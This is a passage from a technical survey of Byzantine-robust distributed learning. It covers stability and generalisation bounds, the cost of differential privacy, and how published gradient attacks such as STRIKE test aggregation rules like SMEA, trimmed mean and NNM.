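Suppose the loss on each example is convex and L-smooth and its gradient is never longer than C. For T rounds of gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule and a learning rate γ ≤ 1/L, Boudou and colleagues prove stability with

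ε = 2γC²T · (1/((n − f)m) + √κ)

If the losses are also μ-strongly convex, 1/μ replaces γT, so ε no longer grows with the number of rounds.

The proof compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. If the server used the exact honest average, a step on a convex, smooth loss would not move the two models further apart, except that the changed example could add at most 2γC/((n − f)m) to their distance. The honest gradients have a variance of at most C², so the aggregation rule's output in each run lies within √κ · C of the honest average. This error adds at most 2γ√κ · C to the distance per round. Summing over T rounds bounds the distance between the final models, and multiplying by C bounds the difference in their losses.

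Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second. For the trimmed mean with 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, √κ is 0.354. With 1,000 examples per worker, the first term is 0.00006.

The constants make this bound weak. In the strongly convex case, the same example gives ε = 0.71C²/μ. But strong convexity alone limits the excess population loss to C²/(2μ) for every model in the region where gradient norms are at most C. The bound on ε improves on this only if √κ is below 1/4, which for the trimmed mean requires more than 18 workers for each Byzantine one.

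Measuring the honest spread by G instead of C tightens the bound when workers have similar data. For full gradients, the second term in the strongly convex case becomes 2C√κ · G/μ. If G = C/10 and two of the 20 workers are Byzantine, this term is 0.071C²/μ. That is still more than 100 times the lasting training error, κG²/(2μ), because the term is proportional to √κ · G instead of κG².

### An attack that reacts to one changed example

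The 2026 version of the paper proves that a term of this kind can be unavoidable. The proof is for SMEA, which chooses the n − f vectors whose largest variance in any direction is smallest and averages them.

Suppose there are three workers, one of them Byzantine, and the loss on an example z is zθ, with z between −C and C. A worker's gradient is then the average of its examples, whatever the model. All of worker 1's examples are C and all of worker 2's are −C, so the honest average is 0. The attack then depends on what worker 1 sends:

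- If worker 1 sends C, the Byzantine worker sends 2C. The pair C and 2C has a variance of C²/4, while the honest pair has a variance of C². SMEA therefore returns 1.5C in every round, and the model ends at −1.5γCT.
- If one of worker 1's m examples changes from C to 0, worker 1 sends slightly less than C. The Byzantine worker notices and sends an enormous value, which SMEA discards. SMEA returns the honest average, −C/(2m), and the model ends at γCT/(2m).

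Changing a single example shifts the loss on z = C by γC²T(1.5 + 1/(2m)), which exceeds 1.5γC²T however large m is.

With more workers, half of the honest ones send C and half send −C. The Byzantine workers all send

β = C · (1 + (n − f)/(2√(f(n − 2f))))

and SMEA groups them with n − 2f honest workers that sent C. It returns C(1 + ½√(f/(n − 2f))), which is 2.3C for 15 workers and f = 7, although no honest gradient is longer than C. This requires f ≥ n/3, because only then can the Byzantine workers and the honest workers that sent C fill a group of n − f. In this range, the stability of gradient descent with SMEA is at least of order γC²T√(f/(n − 2f)).

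The result extends to sampled gradients if the number of rounds is at least proportional to m, so that the changed example is likely to appear in a minibatch. The attackers then watch worker 1's messages until the example appears.

For f near n/2, the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. With 15 workers and f = 7, SMEA's published coefficient gives √κ = 15, while √(f/(n − 2f)) is 2.6.

### When faulty workers can only poison their data

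Poisoned workers still send true gradients, which makes a smaller bound possible. For SMEA with convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove

ε ≤ 2γC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m))

and a lower bound of the same order. The groups that SMEA selects in the two runs share at least n − 2f workers. Each shared worker, honest or poisoned, contributes gradients of a convex and smooth loss, so this part of the step does not push the models apart. At most f workers differ between the groups, and each of their gradients has length at most C. These workers add at most 2γCf/(n − f) per round. The same upper bound holds for any rule that averages n − f of the gradients, however it selects them.

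The remaining instability comes from how SMEA selects which gradients to average. Suppose three workers send 0, −C and a value just below C. SMEA averages 0 with the positive value. If one of the first worker's examples changes from 0 to −C, that worker's gradient moves slightly towards −C, and SMEA averages it with −C instead. The poisoned worker does not have to change what it sends for this to happen.

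For non-convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove only upper bounds, which also contain √κ for Byzantine failures and f/(n − f) for poisoning when SMEA is the aggregation rule.

### The size of the gap

Stability only bounds the generalisation error from above, so a difference in stability need not produce a difference in generalisation. To connect them, Boudou and colleagues give every worker one example and let only worker 1's example be random, with two equally likely values. With the loss zθ, the generalisation error is then exactly 1/(4(n − f)) times the largest difference in loss between the two possible runs, under either threat. For f ≥ n/3, they conclude that the ratio of the Byzantine error to the worst poisoning error is at least of order

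(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f))

For 15 workers, this expression is 2.0 at f = 5 and 3.0 at f = 7, but it leaves out constants. With the constants from the proofs, the guaranteed ratio is only 1.3 at f = 5 and 1.2 at f = 7. Attackers can raise the ratio to about 3.3 at f = 5 and 3.5 at f = 7 by sending values almost twice as far from C, and nearly the mirror image when the example changes.

Boudou and colleagues also ran the comparison numerically for 15 workers with one example each, five rounds, C = γ = 1, and f from 1 to 7. Under data poisoning, the measured error closely matched the upper bound. In the Byzantine runs, the attackers read worker 1's first message and then sent the most extreme value that SMEA would still select, positive or negative depending on that message. The error was considerably larger than under poisoning for every f, including when f was below one third of the workers.

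When fewer than one third of the workers are Byzantine, the theory does not establish a gap larger than a constant factor. The lower bound for Byzantine workers is then of order f/(n − 2f), which is less than twice f/(n − f). Any group that includes all the Byzantine workers must also include honest gradients of both signs, so the attackers have to send more moderate values. Boudou and colleagues conjecture that this lower bound is tight for gradient descent with SMEA. The experiment cannot settle the question, because a constant factor could also explain the observed gap.

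The gap grows near n/2 because SMEA can return vectors longer than any honest gradient. If the server capped the length of every output at C, two runs could separate by at most 2γC per round, so ε would be at most 2γC²T under any attack. For f ≥ n/3, the poisoning bound is at least half of 2γC²T. Boudou and colleagues suggest limiting the output's length but do not analyse it.

They also recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which let a worker show that its message is a gradient correctly computed from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. This limits Byzantine workers to data poisoning, but the server still needs a robust aggregation rule to defend against that.

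### A large generalisation error need not mean a bad model

Generalisation error is population loss minus training loss, so an attack can increase it by lowering the training loss. In the example with 15 workers, five of them Byzantine, and one data point each, the mirror-image attack causes a generalisation error of about 0.099γC²T. But it raises the expected population loss by only 0.004γC²T compared with training on the honest average. The pseudocode for the published experiment pairs the attackers' two responses so that the model does better on fresh data than on its training data. The generalisation error is therefore negative, and large only in absolute value.

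An attacker who wants a bad model would push it in the same direction whichever value worker 1's example takes. This raises the population loss by about 0.095γC²T, with a generalisation error of less than 0.01γC²T. Poisoned workers can raise the population loss by about 0.05γC²T, so Byzantine workers still do more damage here, but they do it without reacting to individual examples. This construction also cannot give a value of ρ, because a linear loss has no minimum.

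More data reduces the generalisation error even when it does not reduce ε. In the linear example, if worker 1 has m data points, the generalisation error is at most C/(2√m(n − f)) times the largest distance the model can move from zero. With 10,000 data points, this bound is one hundredth of its value with one. More generally, if a model has a fixed number of parameters and stays in a bounded region, its training loss approaches its population loss everywhere in that region as m grows, whatever the attackers do.

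This limits how two published conclusions can be interpreted. Ye and Ling (2024) study networks without a server in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* and conclude that Byzantine workers prevent the generalisation error from vanishing even with infinitely many samples. Ye and colleagues drop the assumption of bounded gradients and find that the attackers' effect depends on heterogeneity but not on the sample size. For a model of fixed size in a bounded region, both conclusions can hold only for the upper bounds, not for the error itself. When parameters outnumber examples, the convergence may be too slow to help, and stability is more useful.

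### Why earlier work found the two threats equivalent

The derivation of ρ from κ makes no assumptions about the faulty workers' messages, so restricting those messages to true gradients does not improve the bound. Since the lower bounds on ρ also apply to data poisoning, poisoned data and arbitrary messages lead to optimisation errors of the same order.

A stability proof compares two runs. A poisoned worker sends gradients of the same loss function in both, which limits how much its messages can change when the model changes slightly, but a Byzantine worker can send unrelated vectors in the two runs.

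Two earlier papers reached equivalence results under other assumptions:

| Work | Honest data | Server's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* | Fixed datasets | Plain sum | Poisoning can steer the shared model wherever a converging gradient attack can |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Fresh examples each round | Trimmed mean of momenta | Excess population loss of the same order |
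| Boudou and colleagues | Fixed datasets | SMEA | Larger generalisation error under Byzantine failures for f ≥ n/3 |

The 2022 equivalence concerns personalised learning, where each user trains their own model and a penalty ties it to a shared one. It assumes that losses are convex, that the learning rate is constant, and that any user with enough consistent data obtains the model those data describe. An attacker can exploit the last assumption by choosing a personal model whose gradient matches the final gradient of the attack, then inventing enough data to make the system learn that model. Boudou and colleagues object that the result does not cover robust aggregation.

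The 2024 result extends the guarantee to unseen data for smooth losses that satisfy the PL condition and have bounded noise and heterogeneity. Because honest workers draw a fresh example in every round, training minimises the population loss directly, and no separate generalisation error arises. Farhadkhani and colleagues also allow b of the m examples at each otherwise honest worker to be corrupt. This adds an error of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, which does not depend on how much the workers differ.

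### A direct bound for strongly convex losses

When the datasets are fixed, strong convexity can replace uniform stability. Suppose the honest training loss is μ-strongly convex for every sample, and the population loss is L-smooth with zero gradient at its minimizer θ°. If the training guarantee holds for every sample, the expected squared distance from the trained model to the minimizer of the training loss is at most 2ρ/μ.

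The gradient of the training loss at θ° averages (n − f)m independent example gradients, and its expected value is zero. If s² is the average variance of those example gradients, the expected squared distance between the training minimum and θ° is at most s²/(μ²(n − f)m). Combining the two distances and using smoothness gives

𝔼[R(θ̂) − R*] ≤ (2L/μ) · ρ + L s²/(μ²(n − f)m)

The second term vanishes as the workers collect more data, and the bound has no √κ term. ρ has the same order under both threats, so this bound does too if L/μ is moderate, in line with the 2024 result. The heterogeneity constants that ρ depends on must hold for every training sample, so they must also account for chance differences between workers whose data come from the same source.

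In the earlier 20-worker example with f = 2, the trimmed mean has a lasting training error of 0.129 and L/μ is 10, so the first term is 2.6 after enough rounds. The initial excess loss is 100 and μ is 0.5, so the PL inequality implies that C is at least 10. However many examples each worker has, the published stability bound then gives an ε of at least 141, or at least 14 if G replaces C as the measure of honest spread.

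## When workers add noise for privacy: what it costs in ρ

A server that follows the algorithm may still be curious about the workers' data, and gradients can reveal a good deal about the examples behind them. Differential privacy limits what such a server can learn. A worker's messages are (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible message histories,

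P(messages from D fall in S) ≤ e^ε · P(messages from D′ fall in S) + δ

When ε and δ are small, the server can hardly tell whether the worker used a particular example. (In this section, ε always means this privacy parameter.)

### How noise widens the honest spread

To meet this definition, a worker shortens any example's gradient that is longer than C, averages the gradients over its m examples, and adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate. For T rounds of full gradients, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* gives a sufficient standard deviation for this noise:

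τ = 2C√(2T ln(1/δ))/(mε)

The noise variance τ² is proportional to T because every round reveals a little more.

Suppose 18 of 20 workers are honest, each with 1,000 examples, and C = 1, T = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Then τ is about 0.096, which is small compared with a gradient of length 1, but across a model's 10,000 parameters the noise gives the honest vectors a total variance of about 87. Real differences between workers contribute at most 1. An (f, κ)-robust rule may err in proportion to this spread, so the noise that honest workers add can make attackers' vectors harder to detect.

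*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports an experiment in which the trimmed mean's advantage over plain averaging narrowed once ε fell below about 10. The trimmed mean's F1 score, which measures how well the model detects the rarer class, fell from 0.393 without noise to 0.119 at one noise level.

### The three terms of the bound

For the loss ‖θ − x‖² on a data point x, Allouah and colleagues state in the *Trilemma* paper that ρ is at least of order

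d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

ignoring constants and logarithms.

The first term comes from privacy alone. Each worker needs noise of about 1/(εm) per coordinate, and averaging over n workers divides the noise variance by n. To prove that no algorithm can avoid this term, Allouah and colleagues run a private distributed algorithm on n copies of one dataset. This gives a private algorithm for that single dataset, with ε larger by a factor of about √n. A known limit for such algorithms then gives the term.

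The last term is the familiar excess loss from requiring robustness, and the middle term is the extra loss from requiring both robustness and privacy. Privacy noise adds about 1/(ε²m²) to the variance among honest workers in each direction, and attackers can exploit this variance just as they exploit G².

The table gives the three terms for 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, with m = 10,000, ε = 0.005 and G = 1.

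| Parameters d | Privacy | Both together | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.00004 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 0.1 |

The joint term is f/d times the privacy term, so it matters only when f is comparable to d or larger. To matter, it must also exceed the robustness term, which requires εm < 1/G. In this example εm is 50, so the workers' data would have to be much more alike, with G below 0.02. For a neural network with millions of parameters and a few dozen Byzantine workers, the joint term is negligible compared with the privacy term.

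### What the theorem establishes

The theorem assumes a very small ε, at most 0.0058 for these values of n and m. Allouah and colleagues say that a different proof could remove this condition but would give a looser bound.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes G ≥ 1 and covers only algorithms with ρ ≤ (f + 1)/(100(n − f)), which is 0.0012 in the example. But the paper's robustness bound requires ρ to be at least f G²/(16(n − 2f)), or 0.0078. No algorithm can satisfy both conditions, and the same conflict arises for every f ≥ 1. The privacy and robustness terms have separate proofs that avoid this conflict, but the proof of the joint term does not, so the paper leaves open whether the joint term is unavoidable.

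The upper bound does not have this problem. For smooth losses that satisfy the PL inequality, Allouah and colleagues achieve the same three terms, up to a factor of ln(1/δ), with worker momentum and SMEA, which averages the n − f vectors whose variance in the worst direction is smallest. Momentum is essential because the noise variance grows in proportion to T and the momentum bound divides it by T, so the privacy term settles at a constant as training gets longer.

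The constants are again large. The part of ρ due to heterogeneity is 960κG²/μ, which is 1,920 times the corresponding term for full gradients without noise.

### Avoiding an extra factor of d

SMEA's guarantee uses the spectral version of κ, which compares the error with the honest variance in the single direction where that variance is largest. In the example with 18 honest workers, the total variance of 87 is spread almost evenly over 17 directions, so the largest variance in any one direction is about 5.5. SMEA's κ of 0.56 then bounds the squared error at about 3.1. The trimmed mean has a smaller κ, 0.125, but this κ multiplies the total variance, so the bound is 10.9.

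The total variance of the noise is about dτ², while its variance in the worst direction is of order τ²(1 + d/(n − f)). Multiplying the worst-direction variance by κ gives two terms. The term containing d is at most of the same order as dτ²/(n − f), the variance of the noise in the honest average, which is present in private training even without attackers. The other term, κτ², does not depend on d and becomes the joint term. With the total variance, the joint term is instead (f/n) · d/(ε²m²), which is f times the error that privacy adds without attackers.

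This comparison is between worst-case bounds, and independent Gaussian noise is far from the worst case for the trimmed mean. Suppose ten of 1,000 workers are Byzantine and the honest ones differ only in their noise. The most damaging attack sends very large values in every coordinate. The trimmed mean then drops the ten smallest honest values, which shifts its output by about 0.027τ per coordinate. The squared error is 0.00074dτ², about one-fourteenth of the bound given by κ and slightly less than the noise in the honest average, 0.00101dτ². The trimmed mean may therefore add much less error than its worst-case bound.

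### Shared randomness between workers

In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan reduce the excess loss caused by privacy noise without trusting the server. Before training, every pair of workers agrees on a secret random seed. In each round, both generate the same noise vector from the seed, and one adds it to its message while the other subtracts it. The server receives only noisy messages, but the shared noise cancels in their sum. Each worker also adds a smaller amount of independent noise.

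The noise that an honest worker shares with a Byzantine worker may not cancel, because the Byzantine worker can omit its half. A Byzantine worker can also give its seeds to the server, and the guarantee covers the case in which all f of them do.

It also protects more than the earlier definition does, because D and D′ may now differ in one worker's entire dataset. Having more examples per worker therefore no longer helps, and m disappears from the bound. Ignoring constants, logarithms and C, the algorithm achieves a ρ of order

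(f + 1)d/(n²ε²) + f/(nε²) + (f/n) · G²

For large models, the first term dominates the second. Without attackers, the smallest possible increase in ρ from privacy noise is of order d/(nε²) if workers add independent noise, and d/(n²ε²) if they trust the server to add it. With 100 workers and f = 5, the coefficients of d/ε² are 0.01 for independent noise, 0.0006 for shared seeds and 0.0001 for a trusted server. Shared seeds lose their advantage over independent noise if f grows in proportion to n.

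The factor f + 1 arises partly because each message still contains as much noise as under independent randomisation, and the aggregation rule has to work before the noise cancels. The algorithm uses CAF, which is related to SMEA but faster. With the trimmed mean, the bound would be about n times worse.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan tested the method with 100 workers, five of them Byzantine. When the Byzantine workers kept their seeds secret from the server, the models reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Attack-free training with a trusted server did equally well. But the privacy guarantees were weak. The MNIST run had ε = 27.8, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about a trillion.

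### A trusted server

If the workers trust the server, they can send exact vectors, and the server can add noise after aggregation. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement. Its privacy guarantee also covers each worker's entire dataset, but it protects the data from people who see the published models, not from the server. The paper assumes that Byzantine workers cannot read honest workers' messages, so its attacker is weaker than in the usual definition.

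The aggregation rule no longer has to tolerate privacy noise, so the trimmed mean is good enough. The server only needs to add enough noise to hide how far one honest worker can move the result. Replacing one worker's vector moves the trimmed mean by at most 2C/(n − 2f), compared with 2C/n for the plain average. With 1,000 workers and f = 250, as in their experiments, the noise therefore needs twice the standard deviation it would need with the plain average. The server also mixes each worker's vector with the previous published update, which further reduces any one worker's influence. Without this step, the privacy error in their bound would grow with the number of rounds.

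Xiang and colleagues bound the squared distance to the minimum. For strongly convex losses, their lower bound implies that the excess loss is at least of order

(f/n) · G²/μ + (1 + f/n) · dG² ln(1/δ)/(με²(n − f)²)

Since f/n is below one half, the factor 1 + f/n is always less than 1.5. The excess loss from requiring both privacy and robustness is therefore of the same order of magnitude as the sum of the excess losses from each alone.

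Their upper bound has a similar form, but it uses C² instead of G² in the privacy term and also depends on L/μ. The two bounds match only when L/μ is moderate and G is comparable to C. The upper bound also requires B² ≤ 1/(600κ), which is 0.0033 for the trimmed mean with 1,000 workers and f = 250.

### Dropping the bound on gradients

The upper bounds above assume that no gradient is longer than C. This assumption fails even for the loss θ²/2, whose gradient grows without limit. If longer gradients occur, shortening them changes the average, and the proofs do not account for the resulting error.

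*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky et al., 2026) removes this assumption. Each worker keeps a running estimate of its gradient. The worker shortens only the difference between its current momentum and that estimate, then adds noise and sends the result. The estimate gradually approaches the gradient, so a worker can convey even a long gradient over several rounds. The proof requires smooth losses and light-tailed minibatch noise, and it limits heterogeneity only at the starting model.

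The result is weaker in other respects. It bounds the average squared gradient norm, with a chosen failure probability, by a constant times R + R^(2/3), where

R = √(d/(n − f))/ε + √κ · √d/ε + √κ

The middle term is the joint cost. It is √(κ(n − f)) times the privacy term, which for the trimmed mean is at least √f, so the joint cost is never the smaller of the two when there is an attacker. (A summary table in the paper divides the joint term by a further √(n − f), but the corollary does not.)

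Islamov and colleagues call their analysis essentially tight because the bound resembles the one in the *Trilemma* paper. But the terms in R are square roots of the usual ones, so they are much larger when the usual terms are small. With κ = 0.01, for example, the robustness term alone adds 0.1 to R, so R^(2/3) is at least 0.215. For training without privacy noise, they prove a separate bound whose lasting term is of order κG².

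### More noise can help on unseen data

Only one of these works provides bounds for unseen data:

| Work | Who adds the noise | What it protects | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues, *Trilemma* | Each worker | One example | Expected excess training loss |
| *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* | Each worker, partly from shared seeds | A worker's dataset | Expected excess training loss |
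| Xiang and colleagues | Trusted server | A worker's dataset | Expected squared distance to the training minimum |
| Islamov and colleagues | Each worker | One example | Squared gradient of the training loss |
| *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect* | Each worker | One example | Generalisation error |

In the last of these, Boudou and colleagues again bound the generalisation error through uniform stability. They find that privacy noise first worsens the stability bound and then improves it.

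With little noise, instability grows in proportion to τ. For convex losses, the noise adds this term to the earlier upper bound:

2γC²T · √κ · (τ/C) · √(1 + d/(n − f))

In the example with 18 honest workers, the added term is 2.3 times the existing √κ term. For SMEA, a lower bound of the same order shows that some growth with the noise is unavoidable when at least a third of the workers are Byzantine.

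The attack used to prove the lower bound resembles the earlier one, in which Byzantine workers reacted to a changed example, but now they must guess from several rounds of noisy messages whether that example is in the training data. More noise spreads out the honest workers' messages, so the Byzantine workers can push the model harder under SMEA. But it also makes their guess less reliable, and the attack depends on that guess.

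The change comes when τ is of order C√T/m, or equivalently when ε/√ln(1/δ) is of order 1. For δ = 0.00001, this means an ε of roughly 3, although the theory does not determine the constant. Above this noise level, differential privacy limits the instability. If the loss always lies between 0 and ℓₘₐₓ, changing one example changes the expected loss by at most ℓₘₐₓ(e^ε − 1 + δ), whatever the Byzantine workers do. This bound goes to zero with ε and δ, but it is useful only when ε is below about 0.69, since the loss can never change by more than ℓₘₐₓ. Boudou and colleagues note that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the range where more noise does harm.

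They also trained models with seven workers and 200 examples per worker. In logistic regression on synthetic data and MNIST, the generalisation error rose with the noise and then fell, as predicted. A small neural network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, though its results were harder to interpret. However, the attack in these experiments searches for the most damaging vector that SMEA will accept and does not involve detecting individual examples, so the experiments confirm the overall pattern but do not test the explanation for it.

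A private model can have a small generalisation error and still be inaccurate, since a model that ignores its training data has an expected generalisation error of zero. The guarantee for unseen data is the sum of ρ and the stability bound. Under strong privacy, halving ε roughly halves the stability bound but quadruples the privacy term in ρ.

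## Testing a claimed guarantee with attacks

If an attack causes an expected excess loss of x on a test problem that meets the guarantee's assumptions, ρ must be at least x. Surviving a list of attacks doesn't prove an upper bound on ρ, because ρ has to cover every possible attack. Bareilles and colleagues note that the same is true of κ*. If the worst known attack causes an expected excess loss of x, the smallest valid ρ lies between x and the value given by a proof.

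### The standard attacks

Five attacks recur in the literature. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* gives formulas for all of them except A Little Is Enough.

- In sign flipping, the Byzantine workers send the honest average multiplied by −1.
- In Fall of Empires, also known as inner-product manipulation, they send some other negative multiple of the honest average, such as −10 times it.
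- In A Little Is Enough, they shift the honest average by a small multiple of the standard deviation in each coordinate, which hides the error within the normal spread.
- In mimic, they all copy one honest worker, usually one whose gradient lies far out along the direction in which honest gradients vary most.
- In label flipping, they change each label y to C − 1 − y, where C is the number of classes, and send the true gradient of the altered data.

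A rule can withstand all five attacks and still have no finite ρ. In the earlier one-step example with honest targets 0, 1, 2 and 3, starting at θ = 10 gives honest gradients of 10, 9, 8 and 7. Suppose the server drops every message whose sign differs from the median's and averages the rest. Sign flipping and Fall of Empires cause no excess loss. A Little Is Enough with a shift of one standard deviation causes 0.025. Mimic causes at most 0.045, as does label flipping that turns a target a into 3 − a. The median's excess loss can reach 0.125, so this rule looks better against these attacks. But if the Byzantine worker sends 1,000, the rule's excess loss is about 19,700, and larger messages raise it without limit.

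### A test procedure

The tester should fix the algorithm, its parameters, the number of rounds and the returned model before running any attack. The tester should then compute ℒ* by minimising the honest loss directly, without any attackers. For least squares, this only requires solving a linear system.

Nobody knows ℒ* for a typical neural network, but we can bound the excess loss from both sides. The lowest known honest loss is at least ℒ*, so subtracting it from the model's honest loss gives a lower bound. If the loss is never negative, the model's honest loss is itself an upper bound. For example, if a model has an honest loss of 0.30 and the lowest known value for the task is 0.02, its excess loss is between 0.28 and 0.30.

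Accuracy cannot replace this measurement. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every example has the same perfect accuracy as one that gives it 0.99, but its average cross-entropy loss is 0.67 instead of 0.01. Accuracy on test images also measures performance on unseen data, whereas most values of ρ refer to loss on the training data.

Adding attackers to a fixed set of honest workers helps show how the error depends on f, because the honest loss and its minimum stay the same. Experimenters usually vary heterogeneity by dividing the data with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly each class is spread over the workers. At α = 0.1 most workers hold only a few classes, and at α = 10 their data are similar.

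If the algorithm is deterministic, a single run with an excess loss above ρ refutes the claim. A randomised algorithm needs runs with several seeds. If the guarantee holds, Markov's inequality limits the chance that k independent runs all have an excess loss of c or more to (ρ/c)ᵏ. For example, the chance that five runs all end at 2ρ or more is at most about 3%. The worst of many attacks may look bad partly by luck, so the tester should repeat it with fresh seeds before rejecting the claim.

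It also helps to try the attacks on a problem with a known answer. Suppose four honest workers have losses ½(θ − a)² with targets a = −1, 0, 0 and 0, and a fifth worker is Byzantine. The average honest loss is smallest at θ = −1/4, and the proven bound on the trimmed mean's lasting error is 1/32. If the Byzantine worker sends the negative of the average honest gradient, training with small steps settles at θ = 0, where the excess loss is 1/32. A set of attacks that causes much less excess loss is too weak, and a lasting error above 1/32 means that the code contains a mistake.

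Testers do not have to write everything themselves. *ByzFL* (2025) presents an open-source Python library for designing and benchmarking robust algorithms.

### The 2023 experiments on MNIST

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. They divided the data very unevenly (α = 0.1), used worker momentum, and ran all five attacks, including optimised versions of A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires, with five seeds each. Without faults, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. The table shows each rule's accuracy, in percent, under the attack that reduced it most.

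| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Krum alone did no better than guessing among ten digits. The most damaging attack depended on the rule. It was A Little Is Enough for Krum, Fall of Empires for the coordinate-wise median, and sign flipping for the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Someone who tested the geometric median only against A Little Is Enough would have measured 92% accuracy without nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) and 81% with it, and concluded that mixing does harm.

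### Why mixing helps when its worst case is worse

NNM at least quadruples the trimmed mean's κ* in this setting, yet it raised the worst measured accuracy from 27% to 79%. An example shows how both can be true.

When data are very uneven across workers, only a few honest workers may have a large gradient for a given parameter. Suppose there are 286 coordinates, one for each possible trio of the 13 honest workers, and in each coordinate that trio sends 1 while the other ten send 0. The honest average is 3/13 in every coordinate, and four Byzantine workers send −3/13. The trimmed mean drops the four lowest values, which are the Byzantine ones, and the four highest, which are the three 1s and one of the 0s. The nine remaining values are all 0, so the model does not change.

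NNM compares whole vectors instead. The squared distance is 110 between any two honest vectors and about 112 between an honest vector and a Byzantine one. The 13 vectors nearest to each honest vector, including itself, are therefore the 13 honest ones. NNM replaces each honest vector with the average of the honest vectors, and the trimmed mean then returns that average.

Without mixing, the trimmed mean's squared error here is 0.3 times the honest variance, fairly close to its maximum of 0.44. Uneven data and a simple attack were enough to produce this error. NNM's worst case is higher, but reaching it takes a more specific arrangement, such as the earlier tilted attack, where the Byzantine vectors form a tight group slightly closer to the centre than some honest ones. The experiments did not test this explanation.

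Success against one attack does not establish a guarantee. In this example, NNM recovers the honest average exactly when the attackers flip signs. But with G = 0, the gradients require B² = 10/3, which puts the breakdown point at 3/16. Four Byzantine workers out of 17 exceed that fraction, so no algorithm has a finite ρ for this class of problems.

### Measured breakdown and the bound

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues looked for the breakdown point in logistic regression on MNIST. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers flipped signs. The server combined NNM with Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, so they withstood three attackers (23%) but not four (29%).

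This limits what anyone can claim for these four algorithms on such data, but it does not show that every algorithm fails at that point. All four used NNM, for which the convergence theorem stops short of the theoretical breakdown point. Repeating the experiment with the trimmed mean alone would help separate the effect of mixing from that of the data, though the MNIST results suggest that the trimmed mean alone might fail even earlier.

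For the same task, Allouah and colleagues estimated the heterogeneity constants heuristically. The newer bound, which uses both G and B, was far smaller than the one that uses only G. This comparison favours the newer bound but does not prove that its computed value is correct, because heuristic estimates do not establish that the heterogeneity limit holds at every θ.

Least squares allows a more direct comparison because L, μ and the honest minimum can be computed exactly. In the earlier comparison with 20 honest workers, the bound became uninformative once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, because even a server that ignored every message would have satisfied it. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to constants in the proof. A gap between the bound and the measured excess loss can also come from attacks that are too weak, and the experiment does not show which cause is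 responsible.

### Stronger attacks since 2025

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, observed that with uneven data, many honest gradients form a dense group some distance from the honest average. Their attack, STRIKE, hides malicious gradients in that group. The attackers draw a line from the honest average towards the coordinate-wise median of the honest gradients and select the n − 2f honest gradients that lie farthest along it. They then place their f vectors among these, as far from the honest average as possible without exceeding the group's diameter.

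STRIKE produces a compact set of n − f vectors that look like honest workers, while the f honest workers outside the set look Byzantine. This reproduces, with real gradients, the ambiguity behind the lower limits on ρ. The attacker needs to know the honest gradients but not the server's rule.

The table gives percentage accuracy on a subset of ImageNet. The rule DnC removes vectors that stand out along the main direction of variation. There are six older attacks for the rules alone and three for the versions with NNM.

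| Rule | Worst older attack | STRIKE |
|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 52.7 | 27.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 51.4 | 43.0 |
| Geometric median | 59.7 | 43.3 |
| DnC | 59.8 | 53.4 |
| NNM, then coordinate-wise median | 57.1 | 39.6 |
| NNM, then geometric median | 58.6 | 40.4 |
| NNM, then DnC | 53.7 | 38.9 |

Under STRIKE, all three rules did worse with NNM than without it. The difference was about three points for the medians, which could be chance, but more than 14 for DnC. This is expected of an attack that resembles NNM's worst case, and it qualifies the 2023 results, in which mixing always improved the worst accuracy. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, DnC's accuracy fell from 75% under the worst older attack to 18% under STRIKE. On CIFAR-10, STRIKE did little more damage than the older attacks to most rules. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because the gradients are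 less skewed there, and they found that STRIKE's advantage shrank as the workers' data became more alike.

An attacker who can query the rule does even more damage. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, 20 honest workers and five attackers trained ResNet-18, a network with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The server used bucketing and an approximate geometric median. In each round, the attackers computed what the server would return for each of four possible messages and used the results to choose among them. Averaged over six seeds, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%, a loss that is hard to call robust. The geometric median still helped, since accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% when the server used the plain average instead.

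In the same work, accuracy depended strongly on heterogeneity. When eight of 25 workers used inner-product manipulation, it was 69% at α = 0.1, 87% at α = 1 and 90% at α = 10.

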